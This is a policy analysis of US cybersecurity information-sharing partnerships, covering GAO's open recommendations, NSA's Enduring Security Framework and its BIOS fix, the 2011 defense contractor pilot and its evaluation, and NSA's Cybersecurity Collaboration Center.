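Companies made several of these complaints in 2010. One outside body said the FBI had briefed it on a threat about five months after the threat was identified. In the fourth row, nine agencies said companies volunteered too little, and none of the outside bodies agreed. Government councils had been much more satisfied in 2010, but the two reviews covered different groups, so the change may not mean that companies have become less open.

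The White House's cybersecurity plan, issued that July, contained eight initiatives that could improve sharing but no measures of whether they had. GAO recommended that the National Cyber Director, the White House official in charge of the plan, add measures based on outcomes. The director's office accepted the finding but rejected the recommendation. In *Cybersecurity* (2024), GAO again asked the office for performance measures, this time for the whole national strategy.

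### What remains open

The reviews of 2015, 2018, 2020 and September 2023 contained 28 recommendations about measuring progress or improving how agencies share information. GAO still listed six of them as unfinished in the second half of 2026.

| Review | Agency | What GAO asked for | Status at GAO's last update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | EPA | Measures of the water sector's progress | Open; EPA expected to finish in December 2026 |
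| 2018 | Treasury | A way to determine how many financial firms use the framework | Open (April 2026) |
| 2020 | Treasury | Data on improvements from using it | Open (February 2025) |
| 2020 | Energy | Data on improvements from using it | Partly addressed (July 2025) |
| 2023 | National Cyber Director | Outcome measures for eight sharing initiatives | Open (December 2024) |
| 2023 | CISA | An assessment of whether agencies use the best mix of sharing methods | Partly addressed (September 2025) |

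CISA's response to GAO shows how easily an agency can offer records of its activity in place of an assessment. CISA sent agendas and notes from its monthly classified briefings, but no evidence that it had compared the briefings with other ways of sharing information.

GAO closed 19 of the other 22 recommendations as implemented, but not all of those closures reflect measured results across a sector. For transportation, GAO accepted a 2017 survey that asked people at a security exercise how much they had learned and whether they would act on it, though it acknowledged that the survey did not capture results across the sector. In food and agriculture, officials concluded in January 2025 that adoption of the framework was unknown because companies had little information and were unwilling to share it. GAO still closed those recommendations as implemented because the agencies had tried and now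 understood the limits of their data.

GAO closed the remaining three as not implemented. One was a request to the Treasury that GAO had replaced with a more specific one. In the other two, GAO asked the food sector's lead agencies for measures of progress, and the agencies replied that they had no plans to develop any because the relationship was voluntary.

### The Congressional Research Service's assessment

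In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service examined how far companies had embraced the partnerships, and whether taking part had led them to spend more on reducing public risk than they would have for business reasons. It had few rigorous studies to draw on, and found that the answers varied by sector.

Its evidence of low interest includes the failure of the food industry's first ISAC and the results of a 2013 study. The study found that fewer than half of the 16 sectors had strong communities actively working on infrastructure protection. Those communities were strongest where an established trade association brought together companies facing the same specific threat.

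There are also cases of apparent success. Space companies founded their own ISAC in 2019, although the government does not treat space as a separate sector. Food companies had kept a small group going inside the information technology ISAC, and in 2023 its leaders relaunched the group as a food and agriculture ISAC, still under the information technology ISAC. In February 2025 the National Association of Secretaries of State, many of whose members run elections, wrote to DHS praising CISA's help, including security checks of polling places, threat briefings and support after incidents.

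These examples show that some people value the partnerships enough to build or defend them, which is stronger evidence of participation than of security. The secretaries of state were responding to a DHS review of CISA's election work, and their members had been receiving CISA's services for free. None of the three cases shows that anyone spent more on protecting the public. The Congressional Research Service cites another discouraging finding from the 2011 study of companies' spending on risk reduction, that many infrastructure owners thought the government would, or should, bear the wider social costs of a terrorist attack on their facilities.

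### The case for benefits that nobody has measured

Defenders of the partnerships can reply that attacks that never happen cannot be counted, and that regular meetings help in a crisis because a company's security chief already knows which official to call and trusts that person with bad news. On this view, outcome data would be scarce even if the partnerships worked well.

Some evidence supports the point about trust. Of the 21 organizations in the September 2023 review, 20 told GAO that strong relationships made sharing more effective. Treasury officials credited their ties with the banking council and ISAC, and one sector council said its long relationship with the FBI brought its members regular briefings. In December 2021, after attackers began exploiting Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used software, federal members of a CISA-led group collected indicators from infrastructure owners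 and distributed them, so a working channel existed when companies needed it. GAO gives no figures on whether companies in the group blocked attacks sooner than companies that relied on public warnings.

It is hard to tell whether a partnership prevented an incident at a single company, but much easier to measure its effect across a large group. A vaccine trial can show that fewer vaccinated people fell ill without identifying which patients the vaccine saved. Researchers could compare members and non-members of a partnership in the same way, if the two groups were similar to begin with.

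### A study that could measure the effect

Researchers could use a waiting list to create two similar groups to compare. Suppose CISA and an ISAC invited several hundred mid-sized water utilities to apply for a package of tailored alerts, training and help from analysts. A lottery would admit half of them at once and the rest a year later. Both groups would keep receiving public alerts, and officials would still warn any utility they knew was under attack. The study would therefore measure what membership adds to those alerts and warnings.

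The main outcome would be how long a utility takes to notice an intruder. Real intrusions are a poor guide to this, because a partnership that helped its members find old, well-hidden ones would make their average detection time look worse. Independent testers could avoid this by staging a harmless break-in at each utility, with its managers' permission, on a date its security staff did not know. The testers would know exactly when each break-in began, and they could count the utilities that never noticed.

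Staged break-ins also keep the study to a manageable size. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs roughly 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)² utilities, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group with a given result. If 40 percent of the waiting utilities noticed the testers within a week and membership raised that to 55 percent, each group would need about 170 utilities. A study that counted real break-ins instead would need about 6,700 in each group if membership cut the share of utilities with a serious intrusion from 5 percent a year to 4 percent.

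CISA's scans could supply a second outcome, the number of days a utility takes to fix a known flaw. In 2022, health department officials made a similar suggestion to GAO, that repeated CISA assessments could reveal improvements if organizations first said whether they used the framework. A lottery would add the comparison group that their idea lacks.

Members might still pass alerts to neighbors on the waiting list, which would hide part of the benefit. Researchers could reduce this by admitting whole regions together, but they would then need more utilities. The results would apply only to utilities willing to join. If no crisis occurred during the year, researchers would also learn little about the value of trust in one, though they could use a surprise exercise to measure how quickly each group acts on an urgent warning.

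Getting permission may be the hardest part, since agencies reported little access to companies' networks in 2010. Companies might be more willing if a university ran the tests and gave the government only group averages, which would also ease their fear of regulation. Agencies could reserve the free services for companies that agreed to take part. EPA got its data in a similar way, as a by-product of assessments utilities had requested.

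## The Enduring Security Framework

DHS set up the sector councils to reach whole industries. In 2009 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks, began running a much smaller forum called the Enduring Security Framework. The forum brought the chief executives of a few large technology and defense companies into secret briefings, where officials told them how an attacker could break their products. It published nothing under its own name for its first 12 years. From 2021 it mainly wrote public guidance, and its last known publication came out in July 2024.

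No independent evaluation of the forum appears to be public. The fullest account of its work is a promotional booklet that NSA prepared for the forum's 15th anniversary in 2024 and that CISA hosts online. Readers can check some of the booklet's claims against released emails and press reports.

### The executive briefings

The booklet dates the forum's origins to October 2008. Gordon England, the deputy defense secretary, had been holding informal roundtables with industry. Officials were also increasingly worried about cases before the committee that reviews foreign investment in American companies. NSA got the job of setting up a forum with DHS, and the executives first met in January 2009. England's successor described the forum publicly in *Defending a New Domain* (Lynn, 2010), writing that chief executives and chief technology officers were meeting regularly with top officials from the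 Defense Department, DHS and the office that oversees the intelligence agencies.

According to an NPR report, GBH's *Cyber Briefings Scare the Bejeezus Out of CEOs* (2012), the executives came to Washington two or three times a year and received top-secret clearances that lasted one day. Officials showed them the kinds of cyberweapons that could hit their companies, including some the US had built for its own use. General Keith Alexander, who ran both NSA and the military's Cyber Command, had told the Senate that if his staff could build such tools, so could other countries. The government hoped the executives would go home and order repairs.

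In June 2012 emails that NSA later released, General Alexander told Google's Eric Schmidt that two deputy secretaries and 18 chief executives had launched the forum about three years earlier (Schmidt and Alexander, 2012). It took on security problems, most of them classified, that no company or agency could solve alone. According to the emails, technical staff from the companies first agreed on a solution. NSA then briefed the chief executives on the threat and asked them to commit their companies to carrying out the solution.

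Alexander was inviting Schmidt to one of these briefings, a four-hour session on mobile devices near San Jose airport that August. Google, Apple and Microsoft had already agreed on a set of security principles, and Alexander wrote that Google's help in deploying them would be "essential". Schmidt replied that he could not attend because he would be on the East Coast. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who had come to earlier sessions, could not attend either. Google had still been contributing below executive level, and Alexander had thanked Brin the previous December for the work of three of its technical staff.

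Companies also gave information to the government. The Information spoke to six people who had attended classified meetings at NSA headquarters with executives from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Intel. These were probably the forum's meetings or closely related ones. The participants said both sides described how hackers had broken into their systems, and that officials asked the executives how they would help the government in a major cyberwar.

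### The BIOS repair

The forum's best-known success concerns the BIOS, the built-in software that starts a computer and loads its operating system. An attacker who corrupts it can leave the machine unable to start, and reinstalling the operating system won't fix it.

At a briefing in spring 2010, US officials told the executives, "We can turn your computer into a brick." According to GBH, the warning was based on research into a design flaw that could let an adversary install a harmful update to this low-level software. Computer makers already knew about the flaw but had not realized an attacker could use it to destroy a machine. They changed the design, and no damage occurred.

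Alexander told Schmidt by email that the main companies involved were Intel, AMD, HP, Dell and Microsoft, and that they had completed the work over the previous 18 months. NSA's booklet dates the project from September 2010 to June 2011 and describes its product as a set of requirements for protecting the BIOS on PCs and servers. The project also developed ways for a computer to report whether its start-up software was intact. The dates may differ because the companies needed another year to build the requirements into their products, though neither source gives that explanation.

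A much more dramatic account came out in December 2013, six months after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, began leaking documents about the agency's surveillance. Debora Plunkett, who ran NSA's cyber defense, told CBS's *60 Minutes* that an analyst had seen a foreign state planning to destroy computers in this way. The attack would have looked like a request to update software. Plunkett said it could "literally take down the US economy" and that NSA believed it would have worked. She did not name the country, but CBS said experts briefed on the operation had identified it as China.

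Security specialists were skeptical. In Errata Security's *How we know the 60 Minutes NSA interview was crap* (2013), the firm's chief executive, Robert Graham, made several objections:

- Plenty of malicious software could already wreck a BIOS, so the supposed plot involved no special technique.
- NSA gave no technical details that an outsider could check.
- Nobody from NSA said on the program that the agency had stopped an attack. Viewers had to infer it from the narration.
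- The same words would fit a much smaller event, such as an analyst reading about an idea on a Chinese hacking forum and sending computer makers a warning.

Graham thought there was "probably some real event behind this". Dan Kaminsky, another well-known researcher, said in InformationWeek's *NSA's Malware Heroics Questioned By Security Experts* that such an attack was certainly possible but that nobody knew whether anyone had planned this one.

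emptywheel's *Did NSA Just Reveal Its China BIOS Story Was Made Up?* (2017) went further. The blog had already argued that China would be ruining itself if it destroyed the world economy. It then pointed to a notice that NSA had sent Congress two days before the broadcast, listing classified information that the agency had authorized for release. The readable parts do not mention a BIOS plot. This is weak evidence, because NSA had blacked out some of the notice and the rest refers broadly to government efforts against cyber threats, which could include the BIOS work.

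The evidence for the repair is much stronger than the evidence for the plot. Both 2012 accounts of the repair predate Snowden's leaks, so NSA was not inventing a success to protect its reputation after them. One is a private email to an executive who could easily have checked the claim with his counterparts. But the NPR report describes only what an adversary could do, and Alexander's email mentions "a threat in that area" without saying that anyone was about to attack. A foreign plan may have prompted the American research, but only NSA's own statements support this. Anne Neuberger, the forum's first chief, calls the threat "imminent" in the booklet.

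Graham's first objection also does not make the repair less valuable. If ordinary malicious software could destroy a BIOS, computer makers had good reason to protect it.

#### Whether the repair made computers safer

Information flowed better in the BIOS case than in anything GAO found in the sector councils. In GAO's 2010 survey, few council insiders said they were getting useful classified information. That same year, a handful of executives received a secret warning that led companies to change how they built computers. Unlike the classified material that DHS had described to GAO as generally not actionable, the BIOS briefing explained how an attack would work, and it went to executives whose companies made the products at risk.

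The repair is also evidence of a security gain, though nobody has measured its size. Neuberger says it protected millions of laptops, computers and servers. The booklet does not explain how NSA got this number or how many older machines received the fix. No wave of BIOS attacks followed, but that could be because nobody tried. The companies might have fixed the flaw eventually without the forum, but they had known about it and left it in place, which suggests that the briefing at least made them act sooner.

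### What NSA credits the forum with before 2021

The booklet lists seven other projects from the years before the forum began publishing.

| Subject | Dates | Claimed result |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced computing | October 2008 to December 2009 | Examined how the US could keep building the most powerful computers |
| Mobile devices | June 2011 to April 2013 | Requirements for letting employees' own devices onto company networks |
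| Network attacks and destructive software | February to October 2012 | Faster use of commercial defenses |
| Recovery from destructive software | August 2013 to September 2016 | Guidance and security requirements |
| Outsourced network services | December 2015 to December 2018 | A tool for assessing risk |
| Risky technology suppliers | March 2017 to December 2019 | Worked out how government and industry could respond together |
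| Reliable time signals | September 2017 to December 2019 | Guidance |

The 2012 project on network attacks is the only one for which the booklet claims that organizations strengthened their defenses, and it does not name them or describe what they changed. The other projects produced studies, requirements, guidance or tools, all of which a company could ignore. The emails confirm that the mobile project existed and that three large companies agreed on its principles, but the emails predate any results.

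There may have been other repairs that NSA has not described. *Lynn*, a Defense Department news story (Parrish, 2011), quotes the deputy secretary as saying, without giving examples, that companies had made upgrades in "several specific instances" after hearing about threats. He called the forum "a very soft touch" and said the government gave no directions.

In his December 2011 email, Alexander told Brin that he wanted the forum's efforts to have "a measurable impact". No NSA measurement of that impact appears to be public.

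### The advantages and costs of a small, senior group

The BIOS project suited a small forum unusually well. Intel and AMD made the processors in nearly all business PCs, Microsoft supplied most of the operating systems, and Dell and HP were among the largest manufacturers. An agreement among these five companies could therefore protect a large share of the market, including customers who had never heard of the forum. The group finished its requirements a little over a year after the spring 2010 briefing, while DHS took two and a half years to write the national plan for the sector councils.

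The executives' rank probably helped too. Redesigning a product costs money and can delay its release, and an engineer who learns of a flaw may not have the authority to approve the expense or the delay. Richard Bejtlich, chief security officer of the security firm Mandiant, told NPR that one chief executive had found Alexander's briefing "a life-changing experience". The story is secondhand, concerns one person, and comes from someone whose firm sold protection against such attacks. But it fits how the forum worked, with engineers settling the technical questions before NSA asked their bosses for a commitment.

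The same model would help a water utility much less. Nobody can fix its network centrally, so its own staff need to know what to look for. Mike McConnell, a former director of national intelligence, said in 2012 that the difficulty was sharing threat information with companies in real time and at an unclassified level. The forum did not solve that problem, because it reached only a select group of executives and kept much of the information secret.

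Secrecy also made the forum's successes hard to believe. NSA could not answer Graham without releasing technical details, and outsiders had no other way to check its account. Jennifer Granick, a civil liberties lawyer at Stanford, said in *Emails Reveal Close Google Relationship with NSA* (Leopold, 2014) that sharing information with companies was "absolutely essential", but she worried that it was happening informally, with no known procedure for getting details of security flaws to the right people. EPIC, a privacy group, had sued NSA for records of its work with Google after Chinese hackers broke into the company's systems (*New Documents Reveal Close Ties Between NSA and Tech Companies*, 2014).

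#### Trust after the Snowden leaks

The most serious objection to the forum is that NSA both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, often by exploiting flaws in the same commercial products. Landau (2014) argues in *Under the Radar* that NSA was nonetheless the right agency for Google to consult after the hack, because no other part of the government had the expertise. NSA had occasionally warned companies about threats for decades. In the 1970s, it told IBM that Soviet agents were listening to executives' calls on the company's private microwave network.

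The leaks made that case harder to accept. In October 2013, documents from Snowden showed that NSA had been intercepting traffic between the data centers of Google and Yahoo. Two weeks after the *60 Minutes* broadcast, the German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that NSA had itself planted back doors in BIOS software. Nate Cardozo, a lawyer at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, told Leopold that he did not doubt NSA had been trying to secure the BIOS. But he suspected it was also searching the same products for weaknesses and might be keeping the best ones for itself. He recommended giving the two jobs to separate agencies.

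This suspicion matters for any forum that NSA runs, because companies cannot tell what the agency has chosen not to share. Even when it gives them a useful warning about one flaw, it may be exploiting another.

Relations with the technology industry suffered. Schmidt, who had written warmly to Alexander in 2012, said after the leaks that NSA's surveillance might be illegal. Landau writes that Microsoft and Yahoo began encrypting customers' email by default only after the October revelations. One of them, a participant in the forum's BIOS project, was thus improving its security partly in response to NSA's spying. Neuberger, who later became NSA's first chief risk officer, saw the damage from inside the agency. In CNAS's *Bridging Washington and Silicon Valley* (2026), she recalls a "painful chasm" that took time to close, and argues that intelligence agencies must disclose enough about their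 methods to show that they obey the law.

It is unclear how much this hurt the forum itself. The booklet claims that industry membership "almost tripled" over the forum's life, and its chart for 2010 to 2023 shows between 13 and 34 members. The low of 13 is hard to reconcile with Alexander's 18 founding chief executives, although he may have been counting people who attended a first meeting rather than lasting members. The booklet doesn't report who left or how often chief executives still came. A company could have stayed on the list after 2013 while sending more junior people and saying less.

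### Public guidance from 2021 to 2024

The forum's second phase began publicly in May 2021 with a paper on threats to 5G mobile networks. The communications sector joined that year, alongside information technology and the defense industry. NSA's *Enduring Security Framework (ESF)* describes a working group chartered by the Defense Department, DHS, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the three industries' sector coordinating councils. NSA provided the secretariat, and the group met under CIPAC's legal authority.

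On paper, the executives remained in charge. According to the booklet, a steering group of chief executives and senior officials set the strategy, an operations group of technology chiefs and agency heads supervised the work, and panels of specialists wrote the recommendations.

The panels covered several subjects:

- **5G networks.** The government's 5G security strategy gave the forum this task. Its papers explained how to stop an intruder from moving through the cloud systems that run a network, and how to secure "slices", separate virtual networks that share the same equipment.
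- **Software supply chains.** Three guides in autumn 2022 addressed developers, suppliers and customers. Two more in late 2023 dealt with open-source code and with software bills of materials, which list the components in a program so that a buyer can tell whether it contains a known flaw.
- **Access to accounts.** Two papers in 2023 covered the management of logins and the difficulties that companies have with multi-factor authentication.
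- **Technical standards.** The July 2024 paper recommended ways for the US government, companies and universities to play a larger part in the bodies that set international standards.

Publishing solved the problem of exclusion, since small companies could download the same guides as large ones, but it also removed much of the forum's original advantage. Other organizations can write good advice about software suppliers, while few can warn a manufacturer about an attack that a foreign government is planning. The member companies may still have received secret briefings while writing the guides, and the booklet describes the work as driven by intelligence, but readers got only the resulting advice.

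Mike Gordon, who chaired the defense industry's sector council, says in the booklet that the forum gave companies important technical insights and a chance to shape the solutions. NSA also reports that many of the 5G papers were the government's first of their kind and that the supply chain series contributed to guidance from NIST. This suggests the work was useful to people who took part or wrote standards. The booklet has no figures on how many companies followed the advice or whether those that did had fewer break-ins. GAO had trouble counting users of NIST's own framework, which suggests that such figures would have been hard to collect.

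### Whether the forum still exists

The forum has probably stopped operating in its public form, though no notice of its closure has been found. The newest item under its name is the standards paper of July 30, 2024, both in an August 2026 archive of NSA's *Press Releases & Statements* and in a September 2026 copy of NSA's *News & Highlights*. The menu on NSA's website listed the forum in December 2024 but no longer did by August 2026.

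DHS removed the forum's legal basis when it closed CIPAC in March 2025. A month later, CISA's *Enduring Security Framework (ESF)* still listed CIPAC as the authority for the forum's activities. The closure cannot explain why the forum released nothing in the seven months before it, but that gap may have been normal, since the forum had gone slightly longer between its previous two releases. DHS introduced a replacement for CIPAC in July 2026, but there is no public sign that NSA has revived the forum under it.

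Some evidence suggests the forum is still active. An undated page about NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the agency's larger program for working with companies, describes the forum in the present tense. The absence of publications is also weak evidence that private meetings have stopped, because the forum met for 12 years before it published anything under its name. Executives could still be attending secret briefings under this name or another.

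NSA's reorganization adds to the uncertainty. In September, Matishak (2026) reported in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* that the agency was replacing its directorates with centers for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence. It was not yet clear where the Collaboration Center, under which NSA's website had listed the forum, would go.

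## NSA's work with defense contractors, from the 2011 pilot to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center

While the executive forum asked a few large manufacturers to change their products, NSA was also trying to protect defense contractors' networks. In summer 2011 it began giving a group of contractors and their internet providers classified data on hackers' tools. An outside evaluation found that the contractors already knew most of it. NSA's current program, the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, opened in 2020 and puts much of its effort into small firms, which have far less security expertise.

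### The 2011 pilot

The Defense Industrial Base pilot relied on signatures, which are patterns that software can recognize in network traffic, such as a feature of a particular malicious file. NSA gave signatures of known hacking tools to the contractors or to internet providers such as AT&T and Verizon, which checked the contractors' traffic for matches. When a provider did the checking, a secret signature could protect a company whose staff never saw it.

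The Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Joint Cybersecurity Services Pilot* (2012) describes the pilot's two defenses. One filtered incoming email and quarantined infected messages, and the other blocked attempts to contact malicious websites. Malicious software inside a company's network usually had to look up the address of its controllers' site before connecting to it. The provider recognized the site's name and redirected the connection to a harmless server.

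On August 16, 2011, about halfway through the pilot's planned 90 days, Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn said it had stopped hundreds of attempted intrusions. According to Miles's *Sharing intelligence helps contractors strengthen cyber defenses*, Lynn also said it had revealed hundreds of signatures "we wouldn't previously have seen". About 20 companies were taking part.

### Carnegie Mellon's evaluation

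A count of blocked intrusions doesn't show how many the companies would have stopped on their own. Carnegie Mellon University examined this question for the Defense Department, but neither appears to have published the assessment, so outsiders know its design only in outline.

It covered 17 companies. According to ExecutiveGov, citing a Washington Post report, the pilot detected 52 cases of malicious activity, and only two of them were detected using NSA data that the companies did not already have. The 52 cases are hard to reconcile with the hundreds of intrusions that Lynn said were stopped, although one case may have involved many emails or connections.

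Senator Carl Levin described the findings in similar terms in March 2012, at the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on U.S. Strategic Command and U.S. Cyber Command*. He said that NSA had provided few signatures that were new to the companies, and that the companies had often caught advanced threats with their own non-signature methods, which NSA probably did not know about. If so, NSA might have learned more from the exchange than the contractors did.

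Unlike GAO's reviews of the sector councils, the evaluation compared what the government supplied with what the companies already knew. That comparison is necessary to tell whether sharing added anything. Reporting only the 52 detections would have made the pilot look far more useful.

Two cases out of 52 are still too few to give a precise estimate. If the 52 cases were independent, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.5 and 13 percent, and the range would be wider if several cases belonged to the same hacking campaign. The figure also counts all cases equally, although one of the two might have led to the theft of a weapon design and many of the other 50 might have been routine. Attacks that neither NSA nor the companies recognized are missing from the total.

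The companies, which included Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon, were also unusual in that they could afford skilled security teams and had years of experience as targets. A small parts supplier might have recognized far fewer of the 52 cases. According to ExecutiveGov, the study concluded that the approach could help companies with weaker defenses.

Finally, the pilot tested only one use of classified information, which was sharing signatures that help a company spot a tool someone has already seen. This is very different from the 2010 BIOS briefing, which explained to manufacturers how an attack on their products would work. It also differs from warning a company about an attack in progress, and counting signatures would not measure the value of a faster warning. General Alexander, then NSA's director, told the same Senate hearing that his staff had watched an adversary trying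 to take about three gigabytes of data from a defense contractor, and that they had to alert the company by a process so slow that he compared it to sending a letter.

The evaluation is therefore good evidence that classified signatures added little for large, well-defended companies, but it is much weaker evidence about smaller companies or other kinds of intelligence.

Nextgov's *DOD to expand public-private cybersecurity project* (2012) reported the study's more favorable finding that internet providers could handle classified NSA data, so the basic arrangement was workable. But Representative James Langevin, a founder of the congressional cybersecurity caucus, said the study confirmed that signatures "alone will never be enough".

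### The government's reply

Alexander did not dispute the numbers, but he told the senators that the assessment came early in the pilot and that the sharing had since improved. He argued that government and industry both needed to contribute because each saw signatures the other missed. He also said the pilot had increased discussion between the two sides. Defense Daily's *Cyber Command Chief Says DIB Pilot Has Taught DoD How To Better* reported his claim that officials had applied lessons from the early shortcomings.

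Alexander's reply to Levin included no later count of detections that would show whether the pilot had improved, as a new program reasonably might. The pilot set out to stop intrusions, so more discussion is a modest benefit.

Alexander also said that a former head of NSA's defensive branch had told him that basic security hygiene, such as configuring systems properly, could stop 80 percent of incoming attacks. This is one official's estimate, reported secondhand, but if it is roughly right, many contractors would gain more from help fixing ordinary weaknesses than from secret signatures. Alexander did not think voluntary cooperation was always enough. According to Dark Reading's *NSA Chief China Behind RSA Attacks*, he supported requiring companies to report some attacks on critical infrastructure.

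Nextgov's *Pentagon cyber-threat sharing program lost participants* (2012) reported that five of the 17 companies withdrew during testing, and that one internet provider withdrew when the pilot ended. A Pentagon spokesman said the five had moved their resources to "other corporate priorities". That fits Carnegie Mellon's finding, since companies had to pay providers to scan their traffic and may have seen little return. But four of the five were considering a modified version in which they would get signatures directly from the government, so they may have objected less to NSA's data than to the cost and trouble of receiving it through a provider.

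### What changed when the program expanded

In January 2012 DHS took over dealings with the internet providers. Its warning team, US-CERT, would now send them indicators, including some from the Defense Department, and the providers would turn these into signatures. The two defenses stayed the same, and a provider still needed the contractor's consent to tell US-CERT that a signature had caught something.

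The government made the arrangement permanent that May, then opened it to every infrastructure sector under the name Enhanced Cybersecurity Services. The Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services* (2013) stated that DHS's 180-day trial had met its goal of sharing threat information effectively with providers, but that goal did not include improving security.

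DHS planned to measure how well the indicators worked. With a customer's permission, a provider could report when an indicator had caught something, which indicator, and the customer's sector, but not the company's name. From these reports DHS could learn which indicators were catching attacks, but not whether the customer already had the same information, which was the problem Carnegie Mellon had found.

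The same complaint came up two years later. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Status of the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Program* (2014) found that DHS was sending providers 50 to 60 indicators three times a week. One of the two providers then operating said most of the information was unclassified and available elsewhere, and that some was redundant. US-CERT analysts reviewed the indicators by hand and had no way to check whether each was unique to the program. The inspector general warned that without a better system DHS could not accurately judge whether the program worked.

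The program also grew slowly. In March 2014 it reached only three of the 16 sectors: defense, energy and communications. In May it had 40 participating organizations. DHS had signed agreements with 22 more companies that wanted to handle the classified data, either to protect customers or to defend their own networks. Most lacked the necessary security, and vetting a company could take eight months. DHS had also left most of the recruiting to the providers, which had little reason to invest in a service with so few customers.

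DHS accepted the inspector general's recommendations to speed up vetting, improve outreach and build a system for managing indicators. The program continued for years, and CISA's *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Fact Sheet* (2021) still listed three services, including email filtering and the blocking of malicious sites.

In April 2012, the Defense Department's chief information officer, Teri Takai, planned to expand the department's own information sharing from 37 participants to 200, according to Nextgov. The 37 were probably in the department's wider program for exchanging threat information with contractors, since the pilot had started with 17.

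### The Cybersecurity Collaboration Center

The center NSA opened in 2020 instead gives contractors practical security services. It works with them largely at the unclassified level, so a company can take part without secure rooms or cleared staff.

Any company in the defense supply chain can apply, including subcontractors and service providers. Bailey Bickley, who heads NSA's work on defense industry security, told ClearanceJobs that the Defense Department's chief information officer pays for the services through competitive contracts, so they cost contractors nothing. To enroll, a company confirms that it is eligible and signs an agreement. NSA (2024) quotes one customer who configured a firewall for the services within 15 minutes. NSA chose the testimonial, but the process is clearly lighter than DHS's vetting of a provider, which took eight months.

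Small firms are the main reason for keeping it simple. Bickley said about 80 percent of contractors are relatively small. Defense One's *Small defense firms are tempting targets for nation-state hackers* (2025) describes a photograph of a real contractor's headquarters that he showed at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. It was a cluttered office with one three-monitor workstation and no other visible computers. Companies like this have little in common with the 17 in the 2011 pilot, and many could not use a classified signature from NSA.

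#### Filtering of internet address lookups

When an employee opens a website, the computer looks up the site's numerical address in an online directory called the domain name system. NSA's filter checks these lookups against lists of malicious sites and blocks any that match. The lists combine commercial data with NSA intelligence, according to *DIB Support and Resources*, a guide from the Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center (DC3). This was one of the two defenses in the 2011 pilot, but a commercial security company now does the filtering instead of the contractor's internet provider.

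NSA began testing the filter with contractors in spring 2020. MeriTalk's *NSA Pilot Providing Secure DNS Services to DIB* reported that Anne Neuberger, then NSA's director of cybersecurity, cited an NSA analysis which found that such filtering could hinder 92 percent of malware attacks. That figure is an estimate of what the method could do, not a result from the pilot. The filter can block an attack only if the attack looks up a site name that is already on a blocklist, so an attacker can get around it by using a new site or hijacking a reputable one. Six weeks into the pilot, FCW's *NSA launches pilot program to secure defense contractors* (2020) quoted Neuberger as saying that NSA had seen the filter block malicious activity. She did not say how many companies were using it.

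#### Scanning of exposed systems

In the second service, attack surface management, NSA examines a company from the outside, as an attacker would. It lists the systems that anyone can reach over the internet, checks them for known flaws with commercial scanners, and tells the company which flaws to fix first. A small firm may not know that an old server is still online, so the list alone can be useful. Most of this work needs no secret intelligence, though NSA's knowledge of which flaws foreign hackers prefer could help set the priorities.

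NSA later extended the testing to companies' internal networks. In 2023 it began a pilot with the security company Horizon3.ai, whose software automatically tries to break into networks and reports the weaknesses it finds. By 2025 the pilot had found 50,000 vulnerabilities at 200 contractors, an average of 250 each, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA*.

Two hundred companies allowed this testing, although none of the agency councils GAO surveyed in 2010 reported much success in getting companies' permission to test their networks. The contractors may have been more willing because the test was free and they had chosen it themselves. They also work for the Defense Department, which already requires security measures in most of its contracts, while a water utility has no comparable customer.

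The number of vulnerabilities measures how much work these companies have to do, and security improves only if they fix the flaws. A second test a few months later could show how many remain. It would also help to know how many were serious, since automated tools can report hundreds of minor problems alongside one that would let an intruder take over the network.

#### Exchange of threat intelligence

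The third service gives contractors unpublished NSA intelligence about threats to their industry and lets them discuss it with the agency. Bickley told ClearanceJobs that this is the main attraction for large companies, while small ones gain more from the security services. That difference makes sense given the 2011 pilot. A large contractor can search its own network for the threats NSA describes and report what it finds, while a company without security staff needs someone else to block them.

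Contractors are also supposed to share information with NSA. When Kristina Walter was the center's chief, she said on NSA's website that industry had proved "just as important in painting our threat pictures" as other government agencies. Carnegie Mellon's finding supports her, since the contractors in 2011 were catching attacks by methods NSA probably did not know. But no public figures show how much contractors now report or how often a report from one company has protected another.

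NSA also advertises the exchange as a way to help contractors meet one requirement of the Defense Department's certification scheme. This gives companies a commercial reason to join that most infrastructure partnerships cannot offer. High enrollment would therefore not prove that contractors find the intelligence useful, because some may join mainly to satisfy the Defense Department.

### How many contractors the center reaches

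The latest enrollment figure appears to be from the August 2025 conference, where Infosecurity Magazine reported that the free services covered 1,000 contractors. NSA puts the defense industry at more than 100,000 companies, so the center was reaching at most about 1 percent of them. The 200 companies that had tested their internal networks were about 0.2 percent.

The table compares this with the earlier programs.

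| Program | Date | Participants | Who supplied the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Industrial Base pilot | 2011 | 17 companies, five of which left | Defense Department |
| Defense Department's wider sharing program | April 2012 | 37, with plans for 200 | Defense Department |
| Enhanced Cybersecurity Services | May 2014 | 40 organizations | DHS inspector general |
| Address filtering pilot | June 2020 | Not disclosed | NSA |
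| Cybersecurity Collaboration Center | August 2025 | 1,000 contractors | NSA |

The center has recruited better than its predecessors, probably in part because it removed the cost and most of the secrecy. One percent may understate what it protects, because some contractors, such as a designer of missile guidance, hold far more sensitive information than others, such as an office furniture supplier. But a count of companies doesn't show whether the center has signed up the ones that matter most, and many small suppliers may never have heard of it.

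### What the center's figures leave out

NSA's largest numbers come from the address filter. In an undated article, NSA reports that the filter handles 70 million lookups a day and has blocked billions of malicious ones since the service began, including some linked to ransomware and foreign governments. The company that runs the filter compiled these statistics.

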